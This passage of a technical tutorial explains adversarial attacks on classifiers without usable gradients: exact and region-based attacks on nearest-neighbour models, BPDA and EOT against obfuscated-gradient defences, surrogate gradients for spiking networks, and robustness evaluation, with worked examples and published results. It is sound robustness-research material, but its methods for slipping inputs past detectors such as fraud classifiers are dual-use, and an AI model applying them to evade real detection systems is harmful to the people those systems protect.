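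As with a tree, the label's gradient is zero inside each cell. Scores are hardly more useful to an attacker, because they are usually shares of the vote. With k = 5, the share can only be a multiple of 20%, and it stays constant until the set of neighbours changes.

The squared distance from an input x to a training point p, ‖x − p‖², changes smoothly with x, and its gradient is 2(x − p). An attacker who has the training points therefore knows how to move x towards any of them. It is harder to find the smallest change that moves x into a cell with a different label.

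### The exact attack for one neighbour

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed how to find the smallest L2 change when k = 1. Let c be a training point of another class and p a training point of the original class. The altered input x + δ must be at least as close to c as to p:

‖x + δ − c‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − p‖²

Multiplying out both sides gives

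‖x + δ‖² − 2c · (x + δ) + ‖c‖² ≤ ‖x + δ‖² − 2p · (x + δ) + ‖p‖²

The term ‖x + δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2(c − p) · (x + δ) ≥ ‖c‖² − ‖p‖²

This constraint is linear in δ and requires the altered input to be on c's side of the flat surface halfway between c and p. The attack minimises ‖δ‖² with one such constraint for every training point of the original class. Because the objective is squared and the constraints are linear, this is a quadratic program, of a kind that solvers can handle in polynomial time. The attacker solves one program for each possible c and keeps the smallest change.

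The program needs no constraints for training points of other classes, because the label is still wrong if one of them is closer than c.

### An example with three points

Take two training points of class B, P = (0.1, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.9), and one of class A, R = (0.9, 0.1). The input (0.2, 0.6) is closest to Q, so it belongs to class B. Write (u₁, u₂) for the altered input. It has to satisfy two constraints:

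- To be closer to R than to P, it needs u₁ ≥ 0.5.
- To be closer to R than to Q, it needs u₁ ≥ u₂.

The quadratic program therefore minimises (u₁ − 0.2)² + (u₂ − 0.6)² under these two constraints. The solution is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.316 from (0.2, 0.6). This point is equally far from all three training points, so the attacker goes slightly past it to avoid a tie.

Simpler methods give the wrong answer here:

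| Method | Point reached | Distance | Label just past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the border between Q and R | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.283 | B, because P is closest |
| Cross the border between P and R | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.300 | B, because Q is closest |
| Move straight towards R | (0.5, 0.386) | 0.369 | A |
| Quadratic program | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.316 | A |

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) claimed that, for k = 1, the smallest change that causes a misclassification always lies on a straight line from the input towards a training point. Wang and colleagues showed that this is false, and that the smallest such change along these lines can be larger than the true minimum by any factor.

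The first two rows of the table are still useful for verification. Any successful change must cross both borders, so it must be at least as large as the distance to the farther one, 0.300. An attacker or verifier can calculate this lower bound without solving an optimization problem.

### Making the exact attack fast

For one image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the exact attack could require solving about 54,000 programs, one for each training image of a different digit. Wang and colleagues start with the closest training images. Once they find an adversarial example at a distance of, say, 1.5, they can skip any training image whose lower bound is above 1.5. This left an average of only 2.5 programs per image.

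They compared several attacks on 100 correctly classified digits with k = 1:

| Method | Average L2 change | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack | 1.491 | 178 s |
| Quadratic programs for the 10 closest points | 1.491 | 108 s |
| Quadratic program for the closest point | 1.530 | 44 s |
| Gradient attack on a soft version of the classifier | 1.616 | 164 s |
| Straight lines, best of 10 | 1.755 | 512 s |
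| Straight line towards the average of another class | 4.561 | 41 s |

The lower bounds averaged 1.370, so even without the exact attack, an evaluator would have known the answer fairly closely.

The method also works when the attacker's budget is measured in L∞ or L1, using a linear program instead of the quadratic one. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, error on digits rose from 3.41% to 27.06% for the one-neighbour classifier and from 1.07% to at least 81.68% for an ordinary neural network. On images of clothing, the two models' errors were close, at 78.25% and 81.85% respectively. Wang and colleagues don't recommend nearest neighbours for harder image tasks, where the classifier makes too many mistakes even without an attack.

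The squared terms cancel only if the classifier itself uses L2 distance. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) proved that finding the nearest input with another label is NP-complete when distances are in L1, and also when features are binary and distance is the number of features that differ. The paper studies these inputs as explanations of the classifier's decisions, but an attacker faces the same mathematical problem. With k = 1, solvers could still handle hundreds of features and thousands of training points in under two minutes. In one example, changing 13 of 784 black-or-white pixels changed the classification of a digit from 4 to 9.

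### More neighbours, more cells

When k is larger than 1, the label depends on a set of neighbours, and each possible set has its own cell. With 2,000 training points, there are at most 2,000 cells for k = 1, about 1.3 billion for k = 3 and 2.7 × 10¹⁴ for k = 5. Many of these cells are empty because no input has that set of neighbours, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which ones.

The quadratic program changes only slightly for k = 3. With two classes, the attacker needs two of the three votes. The attacker picks two points of the other class and one point of the original class to ignore, and the program requires the altered input to be closer to both of the first two than to any remaining point of the original class. With 1,000 training points in each class, there are about 500 million ways to pick these three points. Barceló and colleagues showed that the time needed for an exact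 answer under L2 grows polynomially with the data for any fixed k, but rises very steeply with k, and that this steep rise is probably unavoidable.

This makes it hard to tell whether a larger k makes the classifier more robust. On images of 0s and 8s, Wang and colleagues found these bounds on the average size of the smallest change:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, from an attack | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.786 |
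| Lower bound, from verification | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.183 |

The attack considers only a few combinations of neighbours and misses more of them as k grows, which could explain why robustness appears to improve with k in the attack results. The lower bounds fall slightly, so true robustness could be rising or staying about the same.

Theory suggests that a moderate k isn't enough to make k-nearest neighbours robust where the classes overlap. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that, with a fixed k, robustness there falls to zero as the training set grows. To match the robustness of the most accurate possible classifier, k has to grow roughly as √(dn log n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of training points. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 23,000 neighbours, ignoring a constant factor.

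### Searching some of the cells

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) proposed the region-based attack in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. The exact version finds the point closest to the input in every cell with a different label, which for k = 1 gives the same answer as Wang and colleagues' method. The approximate version searches only the cells containing the 50 training points of other classes that are closest to the input.

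With k = 3, the attacker should first check each cell's label. When a training point of class A sits among points of class B, its neighbours can outvote it, so its own cell may belong to class B.

At k = 1, the approximate attack usually came close to the optimum, with an average L∞ change at most about 4% above it on nine datasets. On the same classifiers, Cheng and colleagues' 2018 label-only attack found changes 1.4 to 4.8 times the optimum. At k = 3 the optimum is unknown, but the region-based attack beat the label-only one on every dataset.

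*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) searches outwards from the input instead. In the three-point example, the search starts in Q's cell and first reaches P's cell, at a distance of 0.1. P is also in class B, so the search continues until it reaches R's cell at 0.316. If the search examines cells strictly in order of distance, the first cell with a different label gives the smallest change that alters the prediction. For a large k, there may be too many cells to examine on the way.

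### Giving the vote a gradient

The attacker can also replace the vote with a smooth function. In soft nearest neighbours, every training point has a share of the vote that shrinks with its distance from the input. A common formula for the share of point xᵢ is

sᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / T) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / T)

where T sets how quickly the influence falls. At the input (0.2, 0.6) with T = 0.1, R has only 0.14% of the vote, but the gradient of its share is (0.022, −0.018). Following it raises u₁ and lowers u₂, which is the right direction. As with soft trees, a very small T makes the gradient too small to use. The gradient of the logarithm of the share is still large, however, so the attacker can follow that instead.

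The soft version can disagree with the real classifier. At (0.5, 0.5) the three points have equal shares of the vote, so class B has two thirds. An attack that stops only when the soft vote changes will move the input further than necessary, unless it also checks the real label along the way.

Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack follows the classifier's actual voting rule more closely. A training point gets a vote if its distance from the input is within a threshold η, the distance to the k-th neighbour. The attack replaces this yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, then uses gradient descent to move the input until selected training points from another class are within the threshold.

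That attack kept η fixed, which can make the change too large. In the three-point example with k = 1, the distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.316 at the start. Moving the input until R is within that distance takes a change of 0.54, although a change of 0.316 is enough to make R the nearest neighbour. The attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) therefore updates η and the selected points as the input moves. It also pushes nearby points of the original class outside the threshold, and starts some runs from training points of other classes.

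They compared the attacks on images of 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each digit. Each entry gives the average L2 change and the approximate total running time:

| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based, exact | 2.475, 30 hours | – | – |
| Region-based, 50 cells | 2.475, 2 hours | 2.986, 11 hours | 3.247, 44 hours |
| Gradient, 2019 | 3.434, 1 minute | 3.913, 1 minute | 3.976, 1 minute |
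| Gradient, 2020 | 2.748, 5 minutes | 2.967, 5 minutes | 3.091, 5 minutes |

The newer gradient attack was 11% worse than the optimum at k = 1, but at k = 3 and k = 5 it found slightly smaller changes than the region-based attack in less than 1% of the time. The 30 hours were due more to the software than to the difficulty of the problem. Wang and colleagues' exact attack took three minutes for 100 images, even with a far larger training set, because it skipped most of the programs and used a faster solver.

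### The same idea on trees

Yang and colleagues designed the region-based attack for any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions with flat sides and gives each region one label. This includes trees as well as nearest neighbours:

| Model | Regions, at most | Constraints per region, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour, n training points | n | n − 1 |
| k nearest neighbours | number of ways to choose k points from n | k(n − k) |
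| Tree with L leaves and depth D | L | D |
| Ensemble of T such trees | Lᵀ | D · T |

Raising k, like adding trees to an ensemble, multiplies the combinations that the attacker has to consider. But the sides of a nearest-neighbour cell can be slanted, so the attacker can't find the closest point in it one feature at a time, as they can in a tree's box.

On random forests, Yang and colleagues searched the 100 regions around nearby training points of other classes. Their search found smaller changes to the input than the label-only attack did on five of the nine datasets. It needs the training data, whereas the MILP and LT-Attack need only the trees.

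### What the attacker needs to know

The quadratic program, the region-based attack and the soft vote all require the training data, the value of k and the distance measure. Sitawarin and Wagner compare the training set to the weights of other models. A bank that released a nearest-neighbour fraud classifier would also expose the payment records stored in it.

An attacker with similar data can build a copy of the classifier, but an attack computed on the copy can fail if the copy lacks some of the original training points. Without P, the three-point example has only the constraint u₁ ≥ u₂, and the program returns (0.4, 0.4), which the real classifier still assigns to class B. Nearest neighbours also resisted most transferred examples in Papernot and colleagues' tests, so an attacker without the training data may have to use a label-only attack.

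Many current systems search for neighbours among the outputs of a neural network rather than among the raw inputs. Barceló and colleagues give the example of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up the passages closest to a query. In such systems, the constraints are linear in the network's output but not in the input, so the quadratic program can't find the input change directly. A soft vote still works if the input is continuous, because the attacker can follow its gradient back through the network. For text, the attacker also has to use that gradient to choose words.

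## Does a non-differentiable part protect a neural network?

PGD makes no progress on a random forest, so some researchers have tried to make neural networks resist it too by adding a non-differentiable step, which leaves the input gradient zero or undefined. They may round pixel values, encode them as rows of zeros and ones, compress the image as a JPEG, or replace the network's last layers with a forest. These defenses usually stop only attacks that need the exact gradient. An attacker who can see the model can use a differentiable substitute for that step when computing the gradient and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

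### A random forest on top of a network

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers, then replaced the last few layers of each with a random forest trained on the output of the remaining layers. They claimed that attackers can't approximate the gradient of such a model. The modified classifiers were almost as accurate as the originals. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of the AlexNet network fell from 83.4% to 82.7%.

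They then attacked both versions of AlexNet:

| Attack | Success on the original | Success with the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack | 100% | 0% |
| The same attack, transferred from the original | – | 4.8% |
| ZOO | 89.7% | 5.4% |
| Substitute trained on queries, ε = 0.1 | 47.2% | 44.9% |

The 0% result is little evidence of robustness, because the attack had no gradient to follow. ZOO is also a weak test for a forest, because the small steps it takes rarely cross a threshold in the trees. In the transfer test, the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, and it stopped as soon as an example crossed the original network's decision boundary. Examples that went further past the boundary might have transferred more often.

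The substitute attack, for which any error counted as a success, worked almost as well with the forest as without it. On VGG-16, a larger network, its success rate was 70.3% without the forest and 69.7% with it.

Ding and colleagues also ran Boundary Attack, but only for 100 steps. With the forest in place, the average L2 distance of the changes it found rose from 4.58 to 5.87 on AlexNet but fell from 16.6 to 11.1 on a network for handwritten digits.

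The forest gave less protection when it replaced only the layers closest to AlexNet's output, with 36.9% of the transferred examples succeeding instead of 4.8%. A small change to the image grows as it passes through the layers, so a forest near the output receives features that the attack has already altered heavily.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A year earlier, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had examined defences that make gradients useless. They call gradient masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and describe three kinds:

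- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because of a non-differentiable operation or a numerical error. Rounding has this effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an input.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. If each of 50 steps halves the slope, the final slope is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original. If each step doubles it, the slope grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

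A defence can shatter gradients by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one that computed log(exp(y)) on the network's outputs. Mathematically this returns y, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Removing the operation was enough to break the defence.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Suppose a preprocessor g cleans the input before the network computes a score s, so the whole model computes s(g(x)). By the chain rule, the input gradient is

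∇ₓ s(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇s(g(x))

where ∇s(g(x)) is the network's gradient at the cleaned input, and J(x) is the table of slopes of g, one for each pair of input and output features. If g rounds its input, every entry in J is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product.

But a preprocessor can't change the input much, or the network would no longer recognise it. This means that g(x) ≈ x. The function that returns x unchanged has a slope of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to every other feature. Using these slopes for J gives

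∇ₓ s(g(x)) ≈ ∇s(g(x))

Athalye and colleagues named the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real preprocessor in the forward pass and uses the differentiable stand-in only in the backward pass.

The true slope of rounding is 0 between jumps, but a slope of 1 describes the trend over a longer distance, because raising the input by 1 also raises the rounded value by 1.

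The small ReLU network from earlier shows one backward pass. Its score is

s = 4 · max(0, x₁ − 0.2) + 2 · max(0, x₂ − 0.1) − 1

Suppose a defence rounds both features to the nearest tenth, and the input is (0.32, 0.28).

1. Rounding gives (0.3, 0.3), where the network's score is −0.2.
2. Both units are on, so the network's gradient there is (4, 2).
3. The true slope of rounding would turn this into (0, 0). BPDA uses a slope of 1 and keeps (4, 2).
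4. An FGSM step with ε = 0.05 moves the original input to (0.37, 0.33).
5. Rounding now gives (0.4, 0.3), where the score is +0.2. The label has changed.

PGD with steps of 0.01 would also succeed. The score would stay at −0.2 for the first few steps, but BPDA would keep returning the same direction until x₁ passed 0.35.

The attacker still needs the real rounding on the forward pass. Without it, a step of 0.027 to (0.347, 0.307) appears to succeed, with a score of +0.002, but the defended model rounds this point back to (0.3, 0.3) and returns the original label. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against one defence and ineffective against another.

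The method can replace any non-differentiable layer, not just a preprocessor, with a similar differentiable function on the backward pass. Because the gradients are slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps.

### Averaging over random transformations

Some defences resize, shift or crop the image at random before classifying it. A gradient from one run applies only to the transformation used in that run. Suppose a defence picks one of three image sizes at random, and the score's slope for one pixel is +4, +1 or −2, depending on the size. Raising the pixel's value raises the score on average, but one run in three gives a negative slope.

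The attacker can use the average instead, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average score equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[s(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ s(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ s(tᵢ(x))

At each step, the attacker draws n new transformations, computes a gradient through each and updates the input using the average. In the example, the slopes average to +1. If a transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker uses BPDA to approximate its gradient.

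A randomised defence can give the same input different labels, which makes a successful attack harder to define. An attacker who can submit an input repeatedly needs only one wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues used a stricter test on one defence and counted an example as adversarial only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. These four show how far accuracy fell:

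| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| JPEG and other input transformations | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, like a test in a decision tree. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 in the backward pass. PixelDefend uses a second neural network to move the image towards more typical ones, and this computation is so long that its gradients vanish. BPDA avoids the vanishing gradients by treating the whole computation as if it returned the image unchanged.

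Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. BPDA succeeded on 45% of digits. Against defences like this, an attacker can also search only among images that the preprocessor should leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would not alter. The real defence did alter them, because its search for the closest image was imprecise.

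Ding and colleagues cited this work but reported no BPDA attack on their forest. The layers they removed would be an obvious stand-in for the forest, because they did the same job and have gradients. A sigmoid-smoothed copy of the trees would be another. The attacker could also avoid differentiating the forest by choosing an image of another class and using the lower layers' gradients to make the attacked image's features match that image's features. If both sets of features end up in the same leaves, the forest must give the same answer. Tramèr and colleagues used feature matching against several other defences.

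### When the stand-in is poor

BPDA with the identity function can fail when g(x) is far from x. Suppose a preprocessor swaps the two features before they reach the linear fraud classifier, so the score is 3x₂ − 2x₁ − 1. The true gradient is (−2, 3), but BPDA with the identity gives (3, −2). A step meant to lower the score would raise it. An attacker who knows about the swap can reverse it, but many real transformations are harder to describe.

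One option is to train a neural network to imitate the transformation. The designers of BaRT, a defence that applies many random image transformations in a row, used such stand-ins to test it. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and compared several ways to approximate the slopes. The table shows accuracy after PGD, averaged over random transformations, on photographs in ten classes:

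| Slopes used in the attack | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all of them | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact slopes where they exist, stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The attack worked less well with the trained stand-ins than when it treated the transformations as if they did nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in depended only on input pixels less than 11 pixels away, while cropping can move pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The stand-ins were also trained on clean images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. When an attack passes through several stand-ins, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

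Even exact gradients and averaging may not be enough for a strong attack. Sitawarin and colleagues built a stronger version of the defence using only differentiable transformations. Its accuracy was 70.8% under a standard EOT attack, but fell to 6.3% after they changed the attack's loss function and optimiser.

### A defence designed to resist BPDA

*Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) deliberately uses a preprocessor whose output is far from its input. The preprocessor must also be non-differentiable, produce random output, and leave the network's predictions unchanged. The paper's main design first removes fine detail with a variant of JPEG compression, then randomly stretches or squeezes the image along a grid, which moves pixels away from their original positions.

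On unaltered photographs, accuracy was 95%. The attacks tried to force a particular wrong class within a fixed L2 budget:

| Attack | Success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 2% | 57% |
| BPDA with EOT | 7% | 58% |
| EOT through the distortion only, up to 10,000 rounds | 90% | 8% |

The low success rates in the first two rows understate the damage. Accuracy had already fallen by more than a third, but the model assigned most of the misclassified inputs to classes other than the one the attacker wanted.

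For the third attack, Qiu and colleagues ignored the compression when computing gradients, averaged over the random distortions, and kept trying the results on the full defence until one worked. The attack's success rate reached 40% after 50 rounds and 90% after 7,424. They considered it impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours. Applying the compression three times kept the success rate below 50% for all 10,000 rounds.

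Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument because they don't consider a defence more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra time can still matter to a fraudster in a hurry, but it doesn't show that there are no adversarial examples. The attack was also far from efficient, since it gave the search no information about the compression. An attacker could run the compression as normal on the forward pass, treat it as the identity function on the backward pass, and differentiate through the distortion, as Sitawarin and colleagues did where exact slopes were available.

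The distortion later became one of the techniques in *FenceBox* (2020), a toolkit of image transformations for defending classifiers.

### Networks with jumps inside

Other defences put the non-differentiable step in the network's hidden layers. k-Winners-Take-All, for example, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps at many points, and each gradient describes the loss only very close to the input where it was computed.

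Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points around the input before each step of the attack. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for a network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for one trained on adversarial examples. Averaging works here, unlike on a tree, because the network's output still has slopes between its jumps.

Rounding only the final scores gives even less protection. An attacker can estimate the gradient with wide steps, as with the rounded percentages earlier, or remove the rounding if they have the model.

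A binarised network allows each hidden unit to output only +1 or −1. The three-tree model is a small example, because each of its tests acts like one such unit. Apart from ties, its sum is

sign(x₁ − 0.5) + sign(x₂ − 0.4) + 0.5 · sign(x₁ − 0.7)

where sign gives +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The exact gradient is zero, so ordinary backpropagation can't train a network of these units either. Developers get around this with a surrogate gradient, a made-up slope for the backward pass. One common choice uses a slope of 1 when a unit's input is between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere.

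An attacker can use the same trick on the input. At (0.3, 0.3), all three units are within that range, so the surrogate gradient is (1.5, 1). FGSM with ε = 0.21 moves the input to (0.51, 0.51), which the network assigns to class A. This is BPDA again. Athalye and colleagues describe its identity version as essentially the straight-through estimator, an older method for training networks with jumps.

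The attack can fail if the surrogate is too narrow or too wide. If its slope is 1 only within 0.15 of a threshold, the gradient at (0.3, 0.3) is (0, 1), so FGSM moves only x₂. The result, (0.3, 0.51), is still class B. With a very wide surrogate, thresholds far beyond the attacker's reach can affect the gradient. For example, if the sum also dropped by 4 when x₁ passed 2, a surrogate that extended that far could make the slope for x₁ negative.

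### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks also have units whose output jumps, but these units work over several time steps. Each neuron has a membrane potential, which builds up as input arrives and leaks away between steps. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and the potential resets to zero. These networks suit low-power chips because their neurons communicate only through spikes.

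If a neuron keeps half its potential from one step to the next and has a threshold of 1, a constant input of 0.6 brings its potential to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so it spikes at the third step. Over four steps, any constant input from 0.54 to 0.66 produces exactly one spike, so the spike count is flat in that range, although the timing can change.

Developers train these networks with surrogate gradients too. Attacks that use such gradients can be very effective. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), FGSM reduced an ordinary spiking network to 5.92% accuracy. But the finished network doesn't need the surrogate to make predictions, so the surrogate may be missing from the network's files. The best surrogate for training also may not be the best one for an attack.

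*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) compares surrogates on a network for CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rate of FGSM with ε = 8/255. The last column is a new surrogate, which adapts to the network under attack:

| Surrogate used in training | Attack with the same surrogate | Attack with the best other fixed surrogate | Attack with the adaptive surrogate |
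|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 29.25% | 65.35% | 79.85% |
| Rectangle, width 1 | 52.36% | 68.56% | 79.56% |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 73.03% | 59.41% | 84.68% |
| Arctangent curve | 66.91% | 60.98% | 82.07% |
| Triangle | 36.31% | 68.09% | 79.77% |

An evaluator who reused the narrow rectangle from training would have missed more than half of the adversarial examples that FGSM could find with the adaptive surrogate. That surrogate is a bell curve:

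slope = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(u − V)² / (2σ²))

Here u is the neuron's potential, V is its threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of the potentials in the running network. If the potentials vary widely, the curve is wide, so neurons far from the threshold still contribute to the gradient. The attack also shifts the curve right by σ/2, because most potentials are below the threshold and would otherwise dominate the gradient.

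The advantage was smaller with PGD. On the network trained with the width-1 rectangle, PGD succeeded on 99.81% of images with the training surrogate and 100% with the adaptive one. With a smaller budget, 2/255, the adaptive surrogate did slightly worse than the training surrogate on some networks. On a spiking transformer for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, the two surrogates succeeded on 87.43% and 90.01% of images respectively. An older method with its own fixed surrogate succeeded on only 0.03% of images on the same network, so someone who tested with that method alone would have concluded that the network was almost unbreakable.

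*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the surrogate gradient used in training can make it seem more robust than it is. The paper therefore tries several surrogates on each input until one succeeds, and also uses Square Attack, which needs no surrogate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, still consider gradient-based tests of these networks unreliable because surrogate gradients can vanish. They propose a surrogate whose sharpness adapts during the attack.

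Vanishing surrogate gradients also make some defences hard to judge. The defence in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* reduces the number of neurons near their thresholds by 40%. This could make the network more robust, because a small change is less likely to add or remove a spike. But most surrogates are steepest near the threshold, so the defence may also weaken the gradient that an attacker follows. Comparing attacks that use different surrogates with a black-box attack would help separate the two effects.

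Some spiking networks take only zeros and ones as input, often from cameras that record changes in brightness, so an attacker can't change a pixel by a small amount. The 2025 attack uses the gradient to shortlist pixels, flips each one to measure its real effect, and keeps the useful flips. It then undoes any that are unnecessary. On one dataset, it fooled the network on 82% of inputs by changing fewer than 800 pixels, or about 0.24% of each input.

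### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model may be masking its gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** FGSM shouldn't do better than a well-tuned PGD attack.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- **An unlimited budget doesn't give 100% success.** With no limit, the attacker could replace the input with one from another class.
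- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget doesn't increase success.** Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' results. A version trained on adversarial examples kept 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another network. BPDA later reduced its accuracy to 30%. Ding and colleagues' forest shows the same sign, since the direct gradient attack never succeeded but the substitute attack often did.

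These signs can also come from a badly configured attack. For example, FGSM beat PGD on Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing detector because of PGD's step size. In either case, the evaluator needs a better attack before drawing conclusions about robustness.

A model can also show none of the signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its designers had found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on photographs in 100 classes, using adversarial examples in both cases, and attacked them with ε = 4/255:

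| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD averaged over 25 noise samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| With noise in the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Against ordinary PGD, the noisy network appeared almost ten percentage points more robust than the one without noise. When the attack used averaged gradients, the noisy network was more than six points less robust.

The choice of attack still mattered after averaging. A transformer with the same kind of noise was slightly more accurate than its noise-free version under averaged FGSM, but slightly less accurate under averaged PGD. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the usual tests, but warn that even these may not reveal every masked gradient.

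## How does training for robustness change the choice of attack?

A neural network trained on adversarial examples still has a usable input gradient, so FGSM and PGD still work on it but succeed less often. A tree ensemble trained to resist attacks still has a gradient of zero, so the attacker still has to query the model, train a substitute model or use the trees' structure. A certified model comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size alters its prediction for a given input, so every attack within that size fails on that input.

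### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network on altered inputs instead of the original ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training examples. The inner part is the attacker's task of finding the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. The developer runs PGD on each batch of examples, updates the weights using the altered examples, and repeats the process with the new weights.

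For the logistic-regression fraud classifier, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. With ε = 0.1, it raises the loss of the example payment from 0.60 to 0.85, and training then minimizes this larger loss. Suppose training shrinks the weight on the delivery time from −2 to −0.5, so the score becomes 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1. The payment at (0.6, 0.3) now scores 0.65, and the smallest harmful L∞ change rises from 0.04 to 0.65 / 3.5 = 0.19. FGSM with ε = 0.1 no longer gets the payment past the classifier, but FGSM with ε = 0.2 does, so the attacker can use the same attack with a larger budget.

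Rajhans and Khawarev trained their small neural networks on a mix that included FGSM examples with ε = 0.05. The robustness index, which averages accuracy over a range of budgets, rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.12, and accuracy on unaltered data fell by 2–4%.

### AutoAttack

Adversarial training can also produce a network that merely defeats the attack used in training. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make this easier to detect. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they combine:

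1. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss.
2. APGD with a loss based on ratios of logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which searches at random using only scores, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The automatic step size avoids the mistake that made PGD weaker than FGSM on Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing detector. The ratio loss avoids the rounding problem caused by large weights. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0, the top class's lead divided by the full spread is 2/3, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change that ratio.

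Square Attack is useful for models whose gradients are unreliable, because gradient masking doesn't affect it, as *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) notes.

AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks would make no progress on a tree ensemble, leaving only Square Attack. The standard settings also don't suit a fraud detector, because they are designed for nine wrong classes and a fraud detector has only one.

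### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

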